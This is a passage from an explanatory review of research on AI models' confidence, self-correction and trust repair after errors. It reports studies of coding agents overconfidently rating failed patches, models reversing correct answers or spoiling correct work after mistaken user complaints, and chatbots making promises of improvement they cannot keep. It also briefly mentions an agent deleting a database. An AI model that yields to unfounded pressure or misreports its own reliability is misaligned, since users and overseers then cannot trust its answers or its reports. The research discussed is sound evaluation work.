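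Weatherhead and colleagues found that, among second attempts that failed again, 84.4% repeated the original kind of fault when the model could read its own explanation, compared with 88.8% when it was only asked for a replacement. If the explanations had captured what went wrong and the models had used them, the difference should have been much larger.

In all these experiments, the model can still see its reflection when it retries. A lasting improvement would have to remain after the reflection is removed. *Shockingly Simple Self-retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL* (2026) applies this standard to training on reflections, which should produce better behaviour on independent attempts and "not explanation fluency alone".

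### Noticing an error before anyone points it out

A change of mind can be evidence of an error if the model has had no hint about which answers are wrong. Tao and colleagues found that, on the multiple-choice task, models were roughly 3 to 21 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, a likelihood ratio of 3 means that an answer the model changes had a 43% chance of being wrong, and a ratio of 21 raises that chance to 84%. When the same models rated film reviews from 1 to 10, the ratio was between 0.9 and 1.6, so a change of mind was very little evidence of an error.

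Accuracy on the multiple-choice task still didn't improve, partly because many of the replacement answers were wrong too. But when the model changes its answer, a user could take that as a reason to check the original answer, without relying on the new one.

An explanation that follows a complaint doesn't show that a model can catch errors. The complaint has already identified the wrong answer, so a model that accepts the complaint can explain the error even if it would have approved the same answer a moment earlier. To measure whether a model notices errors, a researcher has to give it a mix of right and wrong answers, without hinting which are which, and count false alarms as well as misses. The chatbot that answered 81 explained its counting only after the user had checked a calendar, so its explanation is no evidence that it would catch a similar mistake on its own.

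## Whether confidence changes after failure

If a model has understood an error, its confidence on similar tasks should change. Suppose the chatbot that answered 81 did so because it counted 31 days in April. After explaining this, it should be less sure about other intervals that cross the end of April, but about as sure as before about intervals within March. If the explanation helps it avoid the mistake, its confidence can stay high, but its accuracy should rise to match. Lowering confidence in the right places requires some knowledge of where the next errors will be, which a general apology for date mistakes does not. Researchers can measure these changes in confidence and accuracy without deciding whether the explanation was true.

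### Three measures of confidence

*Expected calibration error*, or ECE, sorts answers into groups with similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over groups of (group's share of all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

The *Brier score* works on single answers. If p is the confidence in an answer, from 0 to 1, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

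Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Both are 0 for a perfect forecaster. *AUROC*, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It takes every possible pair of one right and one wrong answer and asks how often the right one got the higher confidence:

AUROC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + half the tied pairs) ÷ all pairs

A value of 1 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers completely, and 0.5 is what random confidence would achieve.

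Suppose a model answers four new date questions, the first two correctly and the last two incorrectly. The table gives three invented examples of its confidence in those answers.

| Case | Right | Right | Wrong | Wrong | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any change | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| Everything lowered by 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.255 | 0.5 |
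| Only wrong answers lowered, by 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.045 | 1.0 |

Average confidence falls to 0.55 in both of the changed cases. Lowering confidence on every answer removes most of the calibration error but doesn't help a user tell which answers to check, whereas lowering it only on the wrong answers does. Yet the model that lowered confidence on every answer has the better ECE, so an improvement in calibration alone is poor evidence that a model has learned where it goes wrong.

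### Coding agents that review their own work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) applied these measures to programming. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of difficult software problems whose solutions change about a hundred lines of code on average. A second agent using the same model then reviewed the finished *patch* (the code changes) and estimated the probability that it solved the problem. The reviewer could read the code but not run it. In another version, the researchers prompted the reviewer to look for bugs before giving an estimate.

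| Model | Tasks solved | Predicted after ordinary review | AUROC | Predicted after looking for bugs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.58 | 61% | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.51 | 62% | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.55 | 47% | 0.64 |

After an ordinary review, every model predicted more than twice as many successes as it had achieved, and its confidence barely separated the patches that worked from those that didn't. Reviewers gave 72% of the failed patches at least a 70% chance of being correct.

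Seeing the patch may even have made the estimates less informative. Agents that made their estimates before any attempt, from only the task and the existing code, had AUROCs of 0.62, 0.53 and 0.64, slightly higher for every model than after an ordinary review. In one task about a web browser's dark mode, the agent that judged in advance gave a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. The reviewer saw a tidy patch, wrote that the "logic seems sound" and gave it 82%, but the patch failed. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible solution draws attention away from what made the task hard. However, with only 22 to 35 successes per model, the differences in AUROC could be due to chance.

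The models also gave estimates a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through each attempt, and their confidence fell as they worked. Claude's average dropped from 58% to 37% and then to 17%, which was below its true success rate, while GPT's fell from 67% to 47% and Gemini's from 87% to 67%. Average confidence in the attempts that would succeed stayed within five points of average confidence in those that would fail, so a drop during a single attempt was little sign that the model had noticed trouble. Claude lost slightly more confidence on the tasks it went on to solve (46 points) than on the others (38 points). Gemini is a possible exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 during the work.

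### A general shift or a real signal

Looking for bugs lowered confidence by 12 to 15 points and improved calibration for all three models. To find out why, Kaddour and colleagues measured how far each estimate fell from its level in the ordinary review, then averaged the drops separately for patches that worked and patches that failed.

GPT's confidence fell by 11 points on working patches and 12 on failed ones. This is a *uniform shift*, like the second case in the table of date questions. Such a shift brings an overconfident model's average confidence closer to its actual success rate, but it doesn't help distinguish working patches from failed ones. Applying a standard statistical rescaling to GPT's ordinary estimates reduced the calibration error to 0.01, compared with 0.30 with the search for bugs. The rescaling requires known outcomes but no second look at the code.

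Claude's confidence fell by 8 points on working patches and 16 on failed ones, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. Here the extra doubt was somewhat informative because it was greater for the failed patches, although neither difference was statistically significant. One of the failed patches was a single line that added a field to a library catalogue's search results. An ordinary reviewer gave it 85%, but the reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25% after finding that another function would still leave the field out, which a programmer could check.

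The same distinction applies to apologies. If an overconfident model apologises and then lowers every later confidence estimate by 15 points, it will probably be better calibrated and may well sound wiser, but its user will be no better at picking out the next wrong answer. GPT-5.6 Sol was in roughly this position in Lee's study. An explanation of an error shows understanding only if the model's confidence later drops more on the tasks it is going to fail. "I gave April 31 days" helps identify those tasks, if it is true and the model uses it, while "I should have been more careful" does not.

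Kaddour and colleagues found that the agents' doubts were a poor guide to whether a patch had failed. They never told the agents the results, so their experiment can't show how models respond to learning that they failed.

### Agents that find out they failed

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, did tell models whether they had succeeded. They offered each model a series of nine contracts to write short Python programs, each paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. The model estimated its chance of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned whether it had passed. All of this stayed in the conversation for the next contract. The researchers ran 512 such series per model and chose tasks of which the model could solve half, so accepting every contract would earn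 nothing on average.

Every model was still overconfident at the ninth contract, although failures made up about half of its experience. GPT-4.1's predicted success rate hardly changed. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat but became much choosier. By the fifth contract, it was accepting about half the time, as a model with perfect foresight would. Profits rose most for the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. More capable models tended to learn more from experience, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model.

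These gains came mainly from accepting fewer contracts. AUROC improved only slightly for most models, did not improve for Sonnet 3.5, and got worse for several small models. Lowering every estimate by the same amount can still make money if the model already has some ability to tell easy tasks from hard ones. In an invented example, a model gives half the contracts a 90% chance and succeeds on 70% of them, and gives the other half a 70% chance and succeeds on 30%. It accepts them all and breaks even. If it lowers every estimate by 25 points, the harder half drops to 45% and the model declines those contracts. It then earns an average of 40 cents per accepted contract, with no change in AUROC.

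General humility after failure can therefore help a model decide whether to act, but it is much less useful for judging whether the model has learned what it gets wrong. The small changes in AUROC are more striking given how the tasks were selected. For most of the models, Barkan and colleagues used only problems that every model in the original group had solved or that every one had failed, so the two sets should have been different enough for a model to learn to tell them apart.

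Every contract was a new problem, so the caution carried over to new tasks of the same kind in the same conversation. The experiment doesn't show that it would last into a new conversation. The researchers also told the models to take note of contracts they had accepted and failed, since "this indicates that you were overconfident", so a model that became more cautious was partly following instructions. They had also switched off hidden reasoning so that models couldn't solve a problem before estimating their chances. They never asked the models to explain a failure, so it's unknown whether writing an explanation would have made later estimates more accurate.

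In a separate experiment, ten models estimated their chances of success after every step of longer programming tasks, without learning the outcome. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident, while all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Kaddour and colleagues saw the opposite in Claude Opus 4.5, but they used different models and tasks, and a different way of measuring confidence. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues gave the record of the work to a second agent and told it to look for signs of confusion. Whether an agent's confidence rises or falls during a task may therefore depend a good deal on which agent is asked and how.

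### People and chatbots after the same task

People can often tell that a task went badly before anyone marks it. *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty* (Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2025) compared people with chatbots on this ability. In three of its studies, participants did a few practice questions with the correct answers shown, predicted their score on the main round, completed it without feedback, and then estimated how many they had got right. They identified rough sketches in one study and answered two-choice trivia questions in the others, first about popular culture and then about an unnamed university.

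The table shows the average estimate minus the average true score, so a positive number means overconfidence.

| | Sketches (20): before → after | Popular trivia (22): before → after | University trivia (30): before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | +0.7 → +0.5 | −0.4 → −1.8 | +2.5 → +1.3 |
| ChatGPT | +0.7 → +3.6 | +3.3 → +3.4 | +6.4 → +6.6 |
| Gemini | +9.1 → +13.5 | +4.9 → +6.7 | +1.1 → +3.6 |
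| Claude Sonnet | – | −2.1 → −1.1 | −0.3 → +1.0 |
| Claude Haiku | – | +1.6 → +0.5 | +3.9 → +3.4 |

People lowered their estimates after all three tasks, but Haiku was the only model that did. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the worst case. After practising on five sketches with feedback, it predicted that it would identify ten of twenty sketches. It identified fewer than one on average, and afterwards it estimated that it had identified more than fourteen.

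An article from Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers work, slightly overstates the contrast between people and chatbots. In *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, Bittel writes that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations, but Haiku 3.5 also did so in both studies that tested it, by about 1.1 questions in the first and 0.6 in the second. People's adjustments weren't always improvements either. Their forecast for the popular trivia was about right, but after playing they estimated a score below what guessing would give. Although people became humbler about their trivia scores, their confidence in individual answers didn't separate right from wrong, with AUROCs of 0.50 and 0.52. ChatGPT, Gemini and Sonnet had higher AUROCs than people on the popular trivia.

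Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that chatbots lack such cues. That would explain why completing the task so seldom lowered a chatbot's estimate, though it doesn't account for Haiku's result. The chatbots were free versions from 2024 and early 2025. Running one chatbot 100 times also differs from testing 100 people, because its answers tend to be similar each time.

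### When the user is wrong

A user's complaint is weaker evidence of failure than a failed test, because users make mistakes. The model should lower its confidence according to how often the user is right. If a model is 80% sure of one of two answers and a user who is right 70% of the time picks the other, Bayes' rule reduces the odds from 4 to 1 to about 1.7 to 1, a probability of 63%.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) compared models with this standard. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, chose between two latitudes for a city and then received the answer of a fictional second model with a stated accuracy. When the advice contradicted Gemma's choice, Gemma's confidence fell on average 2.6 times as far as Bayes' rule would justify. In the example above, a drop that large would take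 confidence from 80% to about 37%. Agreement raised Gemma's confidence by close to the correct amount.

These figures come from trials in which the researchers hid the model's first answer from it. When the answer was visible, as in an ordinary chat, the model changed it after contrary advice in 39% of cases, compared with 85% when it was hidden. The model still gave the advice too much weight, but seeing its own answer raised its confidence by more than enough to offset this. A chatbot can therefore give too much weight both to its own earlier answer and to criticism of it, and a user sees only the combined effect.

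More recent models still react similarly to justified and unjustified complaints. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents*, Bui (October 2026) had five Gemini models judge whether a piece of code met each of its requirements, then sent them a complaint that named no failing case. The models' confidence fell by about the same amount whether or not the code met the requirement. Bui calls this a uniform downward shift, nearly the same words Kaddour and colleagues use. The strongest models lost slightly more confidence on requirements the code met than on those it did not.

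Newer models did give in less often, though. On one of the two sets of code, the complaint made Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reverse 28% of its correct verdicts, while the newer Gemini 4.0 Argon reversed 9%. On very hard academic questions, the figures were 70% and 7.5%. Some loss of confidence is reasonable, since real users probably object more often to wrong answers than to right ones, though Bui's simulated complaints did not reflect that pattern. But the models could read the code, so they should have become more doubtful about the requirements it failed to meet than about those it met.

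When a model changes its answer after a user's correction, that is evidence the user was right only if the model accepts valid corrections more often than mistaken ones. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, measured both rates for ten models on multiple-choice questions. They suggested a wrong option when the model had been right, and the right option when it had been wrong. Claude Sonnet 4 abandoned a right answer in 19% of cases and accepted a valid correction in 82%. Dividing the second rate by the first gives a likelihood ratio of 4.2, so a changed answer from Sonnet 4 is fair evidence that the user was right. The ratio is 12.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 9.6 for GPT-4o, but only 2.1 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, which accepted nearly every valid correction and almost half the mistaken ones. The small model SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion, right or wrong, so its ratio is 1 and its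 agreement is no evidence that the user was right.

Gemini 2.5 Flash's ratio is high partly because the model resists changing its answers, and it rejected 41% of the valid corrections. Simply making a model firmer tends to make it reject more valid corrections. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user pressed a different one without giving evidence. They then checked whether the models still corrected wrong answers when given a reference note with the evidence. The training reduced yielding to pressure in 12 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in 9 of those 12 it also made the model less likely to accept good evidence. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 33 points and its justified corrections by about 50. Training for both goals together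 reduced the conflict but didn't eliminate it. Ma and colleagues found that many of the same parts of the network were active in both behaviours, which may be why training one so often affected the other.

Bui tried a different remedy that needs no training. Before reading the user's reply, the agent privately lists the main claims its work depends on, the checks it has made and its confidence in each claim. It consults this list when a complaint arrives. If the complaint is vague, the agent keeps well-supported work and asks for details, and if the complaint is specific, it investigates. In a test with finished reports and calculations, the five models spoiled 41 of 75 correct drafts after mistaken complaints without the list, and 9 with it. After valid complaints, they fixed 24 of 25 flawed drafts without the list, and 23 with it.

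Most of the list's benefit came from its timing. When the agents followed the same rule but wrote the list after reading the complaint, they still spoiled 34 of the 75 drafts. Bui argues that by then the agent is already adopting the critic's view and writes a weaker record to match. The list is not a complete solution, because a smaller model may keep an early guess it has never checked. Bui also tested only Gemini models, with simulated users whose mistaken complaints were usually brief.

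A model nearly always explains an error after the user has complained, so the complaint can influence the explanation too. To find out how confident the model was originally, a user has to ask before objecting, and can then compare that rating with one given afterwards. If the chatbot had rated its count of 81 days at 60% and another count at 95% before the user objected, the difference would be some evidence that its confidence was lower where it was more likely to be wrong.

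## What apologies and explanations do to people's trust

The chatbot's apology may influence how far the user who caught the 81-day mistake trusts its next answer. Researchers call an attempt to restore trust after a failure *trust repair*. It can be an apology, an explanation, a promise to do better or a denial. *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* lists six possible parts of an apology: regret, an explanation, an admission of responsibility, an offer of repair, a promise and a request for forgiveness.

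To measure the effects of apologies and explanations, some researchers ask people which message they prefer, and others ask how much they trust the system. A few record *reliance*, which is whether people follow the system's advice or keep using it. A message can do well on one of these measures and make no difference to another.

### Explaining why a machine might err

Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003), in *The role of trust in automation reliance*, ran three studies in which university students looked at slides of terrain and indicated whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also gave an answer for each slide. The students considered the aid trustworthy at first, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless they had been told why the aid might err. This explanation increased both their trust and their reliance, "even when the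 trust was unwarranted".

The explanation increased students' trust in the aid without changing the aid itself. If the aid was good, the extra trust corrected an overreaction to a few visible errors and so reduced what automation researchers call *disuse*, or too little reliance. If the aid was bad, the extra trust led students to follow poor advice, which is *misuse*, or too much reliance.

This explanation covered why the aid might go wrong in general, unlike a chatbot's account of a particular mistake. A general explanation could be very useful if people could learn from it *where* to expect errors. For example, students who knew that an aid mistook bushes for soldiers could ignore it on slides full of bushes. They would then rely on it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, which is harder to achieve than an increase in reliance.

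### Apologies for ignorance and for dishonesty

The effect of an apology between people depends on what the person is apologising for. Kim and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the shadow of suspicion*, showed 200 students a filmed job interview with a tax accountant. The recruiter tells her that, according to references from her last employer, she filed a return that understated a client's capital gains. In half of the films the alleged reason is that she didn't know the tax rules well enough, and in the other half that she did it on purpose. She then either admits responsibility and apologises, saying it won't happen again, or denies the allegation and blames office politics. The students, playing the manager who would hire her, rated her on scales from 1 to 7.

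| Alleged reason | Her reply | Competence | Integrity | Likelihood of hiring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't know the rules | Apology | 4.56 | 5.32 | 4.56 |
| Didn't know the rules | Denial | 4.46 | 4.27 | 4.22 |
| Did it on purpose | Apology | 5.74 | 2.73 | 3.57 |
| Did it on purpose | Denial | 5.62 | 4.39 | 4.45 |

Denial worked better against the charge of dishonesty, and apology generally worked better against the charge of ignorance, although the difference in hiring scores after a charge of ignorance (0.34 points, with about 50 students per group) could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues argue that people treat a single success as proof of ability and a single failure as a lapse, so admitting ignorance does little damage to trust. But people treat a single dishonest act as proof of dishonesty, and an apology confirms that the act took place.

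The competence ratings matter most for judging reliability. Apologising for ignorance made the accountant seem about a point more honest than denying it did, but it hardly changed how competent she seemed. Kim and colleagues found that students were more willing to hire her because she seemed more honest, though they thought no better of her knowledge of tax. A user who trusts a chatbot more after a frank apology may likewise be responding to its apparent honesty rather than its competence.

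The theory also fits chatbots less well than accountants. An accountant who gets a hard return right probably knows the rules and can do it again. A chatbot may count an interval correctly and then get it wrong when someone asks the same question in a new conversation, so one correct answer is weaker evidence of ability.

In a second experiment, 444 students also read an official ruling on whether the accusation was true. When the ruling found that she had misfiled out of ignorance, students rated their likelihood of hiring her at 4.21 on average if she had apologised and 2.85 if she had denied it. When it cleared her of deliberate misfiling, the average was lower if she had apologised (4.38) than if she had denied it (5.67). People therefore penalise a false apology when they learn it was false. Chatbot users rarely get such a ruling, and Mishra could tell that Claude's apology about the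 two circles was mistaken only because the altered drawing was Mishra's own.

### Repeated failures and broken promises

A user who keeps working with a system will see more than one mistake. In *Three Strikes and you are out!*, Esterwood and Robert (2023) had people do a task with a robot co-worker that made repeated mistakes. After each mistake, the robot gave an apology, an explanation, a promise or a denial. It used only one of these strategies with each participant. According to the University of Michigan, where both researchers work, 240 people took part and the robot made three mistakes.

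No strategy fully restored the robot's trustworthiness. Apologies, explanations and promises did about equally well after repeated mistakes, and denials did worst. The first three restored the robot's perceived benevolence (roughly, whether it seems to mean well) but not its perceived ability or integrity. This seems sensible, because by the third mistake the participants had direct evidence of how well the robot worked, and a polite message gave them no reason to ignore it.

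Promises carry an extra risk because they can be broken. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, review two earlier experiments that seem to conflict. Karli and colleagues found that a robot's promise to do better raised trust more than a simple explanation did. Nesset and colleagues found that when a robot made a promise and then failed again, trust fell further than if the robot had not responded to its first failure. *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026) likewise concludes that a broken promise damages trust more than simpler repairs do. The two experiments' results are compatible if a promise raises people's expectations, so that they trust the robot more at first but lose more trust when it fails again.

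Chatbots readily promise not to repeat a mistake, but they usually can't carry that promise into a new conversation. The user may well remember it, and if they see the same mistake a week later, they learn of a limitation that the promise hid.

Tabatabaei and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot arm. They programmed the robot to fail in three of the puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or didn't close its gripper properly and carried on as if it had picked up the piece. After one failure, it gave no sign that anything was wrong. After another, it said that something might have gone wrong, apologised for any trouble and asked its partner to make any needed fixes. After the remaining failure, it named the fault, apologised and corrected the error if a piece had been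 misplaced or dropped. The order of these responses varied between participants.

Participants rated how reliable, consistent, competent and skilled the robot seemed. The average rating fell from 6.66 out of 7 before any failure to 5.69 after the first one. When the robot had misplaced or failed to grasp a piece, participants rated it higher if it gave either kind of acknowledgement than if it said nothing. When it had frozen, acknowledgement made no significant difference, perhaps because the robot had already resumed work and its partner had nothing to fix.

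Participants trusted the robot about as much after the vague apology as after the correct, specific diagnosis, even though the diagnosis came with a repair. With 54 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit from the diagnosis. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite an earlier study by LeMasurier and colleagues in which detailed explanations restored more trust than generic ones.

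Half of the participants in a larger group might react differently when the same fault recurs, since a familiar fault is easier to plan around. The paper's detailed results show that repeating one failure did less damage to perceived intelligence than a mixture of failures, but only after the second failure. The difference in trust was not statistically significant, although the abstract reports less damage to both.

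### Apologies from chatbots

In *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025), 162 people read conversations in which a fictional user, Alice, catches a chatbot's mistake. The chatbot suggests nursing or teaching when she has described interests that suit an engineer, cites an article that doesn't exist, or gives the wrong time for a booking. Participants then saw two possible apologies side by side and picked one. A *rote* apology was little more than "I'm sorry", an *explanatory* apology added a cause, and an *empathic* one described the harm to the user. For each mistake, the same successful correction followed every apology.

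People preferred the explanatory apology overall, and most clearly for the booking. They preferred the empathic one for the biased career advice, and some objected that the explanation, which mentioned stereotypes in the training data, shifted the blame. This is a little like the accountant's case, because people can see biased advice as a moral failing and an explanation of its cause as an excuse. For the invented article, none of the differences between apologies was significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

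These are preferences for a kind of apology, not measures of trust in the chatbot. When people chose the explanatory apology, they said about half the time that they appreciated an explanation, but they called the chatbot more trustworthy in only 4.5% of cases. The study also asked whether people would trust a chatbot to be right next time, but it compared the answers by type of mistake, not by type of apology. People expected a correct answer more after the booking error than after the other two.

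The researchers wrote the apologies themselves, so the explanations weren't about errors a model had actually made. The explanation for the invented article was that the chatbot generates responses from patterns in its training data without checking them in real time. That would also be true of a correct citation, so it can't help a user tell which citations to check.

In a Pacific Northwest National Laboratory study, *Mitigative Strategies for Recovering from Large Language Model Trust Violations* (2025), Martell, Baweja and Dreslin showed 68 people a language model's answers to 20 trivia questions. Only the third answer was wrong. Each participant received one of three remedies: confidence scores, an explanation of what the system could do, or a way to give it feedback. After every answer, participants rated its reliability and their overall trust in the model.

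Trust dropped immediately after the error, then recovered quickly at first and more slowly later. The recovery did not differ between the three remedies, but because every participant received one of them, it is unclear whether all three helped equally or none helped. Overall trust recovered much more slowly than the reliability ratings, and some participants still expressed distrust after the model had continued to answer correctly.

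In a more practical task, Klein, Wurm and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Failure Communication Strategies for Trust Repair in Human-AI Collaboration*, had people build LEGO cars with a chat assistant's guidance. They varied whether and when the assistant communicated its mistakes. Participants trusted an assistant that communicated its mistakes more than one that made no attempt to repair trust, and early communication tended to work better. They conclude that communicating failures is important for calibrating trust appropriately. But more trust is better calibrated only if people had trusted the assistant too little, which a rise in trust alone doesn't show.

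An early warning still has practical value. Someone who learns right away that a brick is misplaced can move it before building on top of it. Similarly, a robot that detects that its gripper is empty can correct the error before continuing. People therefore have reason to find a system more useful if it can detect its errors without help, even if it makes as many as before.

### Why the findings conflict

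*Having The Right Attitude* (Esterwood and Robert, 2022), an earlier review of robot studies, found three in which apologies repaired trust and three in which they did not. Part of the disagreement is about what "repaired" means, since researchers compare an apology with different things.

| Study | What it compared | What it measured |
|---|---|---|
| Dzindolet and colleagues | An explanation of possible errors with none | Trust and reliance |
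| Kim and colleagues | Apology with denial | Ratings and willingness to hire |
| Esterwood and Robert, *Three Strikes* | Four repairs over repeated mistakes | Perceived trustworthiness |
| Tabatabaei and colleagues | Two kinds of acknowledgement with silence | Trust and perceived intelligence |
| Ashktorab and colleagues | Three wordings, two at a time | Preference |
| Martell and colleagues | Three remedies with one another | Trust and perceived reliability |
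| Klein and colleagues | Communicating mistakes with no repair | Trust |

An apology can work better than silence, as acknowledgement did in the LEGO and tangram experiments, and still leave trust below its original level, as in *Three Strikes*. People can also prefer an apology to other wordings without becoming more willing to use the system. These results are compatible, and anyone who claims that "apologies restore trust" needs to specify which one they mean.

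People's stated trust can also differ from their behaviour. TU Dortmund, a German university, describes a 2026 online experiment in which 261 people used conversational agents that went through a simulated failure. Human-like repairs and explanations restored stated trust to a similar degree, but people who received explanations were significantly more likely to keep using the agent. Continued use is a rough measure, though, because it doesn't distinguish people who accept only the agent's good answers from people who accept everything.

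An explanation tends to be well received after an honest mistake with an easy remedy, such as the wrong booking time, but it may sound like an excuse after something that looks like a moral failing. In *Owning Mistakes Sincerely*, a small online study with 37 participants, people thought agents that accepted the blame and apologised sincerely were more intelligent than agents that blamed others. In Lee's study, however, the most self-critical model was the least accurate.

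After one failure, the wording of an apology or explanation can influence trust because the user has little else to go on. As failures accumulate, the user can judge the system by its record, so wording matters less. Trust can even grow without an apology or explanation if the errors are predictable. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a study by Kahr and colleagues in which logistics professionals came to trust an imperfect AI planning system as they learned to anticipate and adjust its suggestions. The professionals had learned how to get good results from the system, which a better apology could not have taught them.

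### Trust gained while accuracy stays the same

Researchers isolate the effect of wording by keeping the system's performance the same whatever message it gives. Martell and colleagues' model made one error in 20 answers under all three remedies, and the chatbot in *Who's Sorry Now* gave the same correction after every kind of apology. The robot in *Three Strikes* made its mistakes whichever strategy it used. The tangram study is a partial exception because its robot corrected some faults only when it also named them.

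Assigning the wording at random and holding accuracy fixed is good experimental design, but it means the wording carries no information about accuracy. In such an experiment, a reliable system and an unreliable one are equally likely to produce the better apology, so the apology's likelihood ratio is 1. Any trust people gain from the apology is therefore unrelated to how often the system will be right.

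Whether that extra trust does good depends on how much people trusted the chatbot before it apologized. In a made-up example, people who have seen one error expect each of two chatbots to be right 70% of the time, and a good apology raises this to 80%.

| Chatbot | Actual accuracy | Expected before apology | Expected after apology | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 10 points |
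| Second | 60% | 70% | 80% | 10 points | 20 points |

The apology halves users' misjudgement of the first chatbot and doubles their misjudgement of the second. The average misjudgement across the two is 15 points both before and after the apology. A researcher who measured only trust would record the apology as equally successful in both cases, even though users would be no better at telling the two chatbots apart.

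An experiment could test whether users respond sensibly by varying a system's accuracy and the quality of its apologies independently. Each of four groups would work with one combination, such as an accurate system that apologises badly or an inaccurate one that apologises well. If people's reliance followed the apologies more closely than the accuracy, the wording would be misleading them. The studies by Dzindolet and colleagues come closest to this, since the explanation raised trust in the aids whether or not they deserved it.

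Outside the laboratory, more accurate models might also write better accounts of their errors. These experiments cannot rule that out, because the researchers deliberately made wording independent of accuracy. But nearly all current models apologise well, and the experiments suggest that people respond to an apology even when it is unrelated to accuracy.

### When one error costs too much trust

Trying to repair trust is defensible because people sometimes react too strongly to a single error. Researchers call this reaction *algorithm aversion*, which means avoiding an algorithm after seeing it err, even when using it would serve people better. A student who ignores a reliable aid after seeing it miss one soldier will probably miss more soldiers. A truthful explanation that persuades the student to use the aid again does some good, even if it contains no new evidence about the aid's accuracy.

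How much trust *should* one error cost? A simple way to estimate it is to treat a user's starting opinion as if it were a record of earlier answers:

expected accuracy = (earlier right answers + new right answers) ÷ (all earlier answers + all new answers)

In Martell and colleagues' sequence, the model gives two right answers, makes one error, and then gives 17 more right answers. Suppose two users start this sequence with different opinions of the model. The first user's opinion is as strong as if they had already seen it get 19 answers out of 20 right. The second knows almost nothing about the model, so their opinion is only as strong as if they had seen it get one answer out of two right.

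| Starting opinion | After two right answers | After the error | After all 20 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 right out of 20 | 95% | 91% | 95% |
| 1 right out of 2 | 75% | 60% | 91% |

The experienced user should lose about 4 points of trust and the newcomer about 15, so a sharp drop after an early error isn't always an overreaction. The newcomer's trust also recovers more slowly with each further right answer, much as participants' trust did in the experiment. Martell and colleagues' results contain better evidence that participants punished errors too heavily, because their overall trust lagged far behind their own ratings of the answers. But this isn't conclusive, since a person can accept that the latest answer is right and still worry about the next one.

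The harm an error does matters too. A model that gets one trivia question in 20 wrong is still useful for a quiz, but it would be disastrous if an agent deleted one of the 20 databases it handled. After one incident, Crane had good reason to restrict what an agent could delete, whatever its overall error rate.

When users distrust a model too much, the most useful message gives them the evidence of accuracy they lack. Suppose the calendar chatbot's developer had tested it on 1,000 date questions and it had answered 950 correctly. A note reporting that result would justify more trust than an apology could, because a developer whose chatbot had answered only 600 correctly could not truthfully send the same note. An apology might still persuade an annoyed user to read the note. But someone has to measure the accuracy first, because users can't tell from an apology whether they are being too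 harsh.

Esterwood draws a similar lesson from the robot that kept failing. In a University of Michigan School of Information article, he advises that robots should master a new task before they try to repair trust, since they otherwise risk losing it permanently.

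## Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

An apology after a failure can change how much people trust a system without giving them any information about its accuracy. An explanation that comes with an answer might be more useful, because readers can check it for flaws. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Researchers have to measure the two separately, because an explanation that makes people accept every answer will look helpful if only the right answers are counted.

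### Eight exam problems

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed people an AI model's answers to eight problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. Half of the answers were wrong. The researchers chose participants without expertise in the subjects and paid them a bonus of 25 cents for each answer they judged correctly.

Each of the five groups had 25 participants. One group saw only the answer. The other four also saw, respectively, the model's written reasoning, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards to support the answer, and an explanation giving points for and against the answer. The last two columns of the table were calculated from the paper's acceptance rates and do not appear in the paper.

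| What participants saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Ratio of the two | Chance that a rejected answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 1.11 | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 1.28 | 62% |
| Summary of reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 1.29 | 59% |
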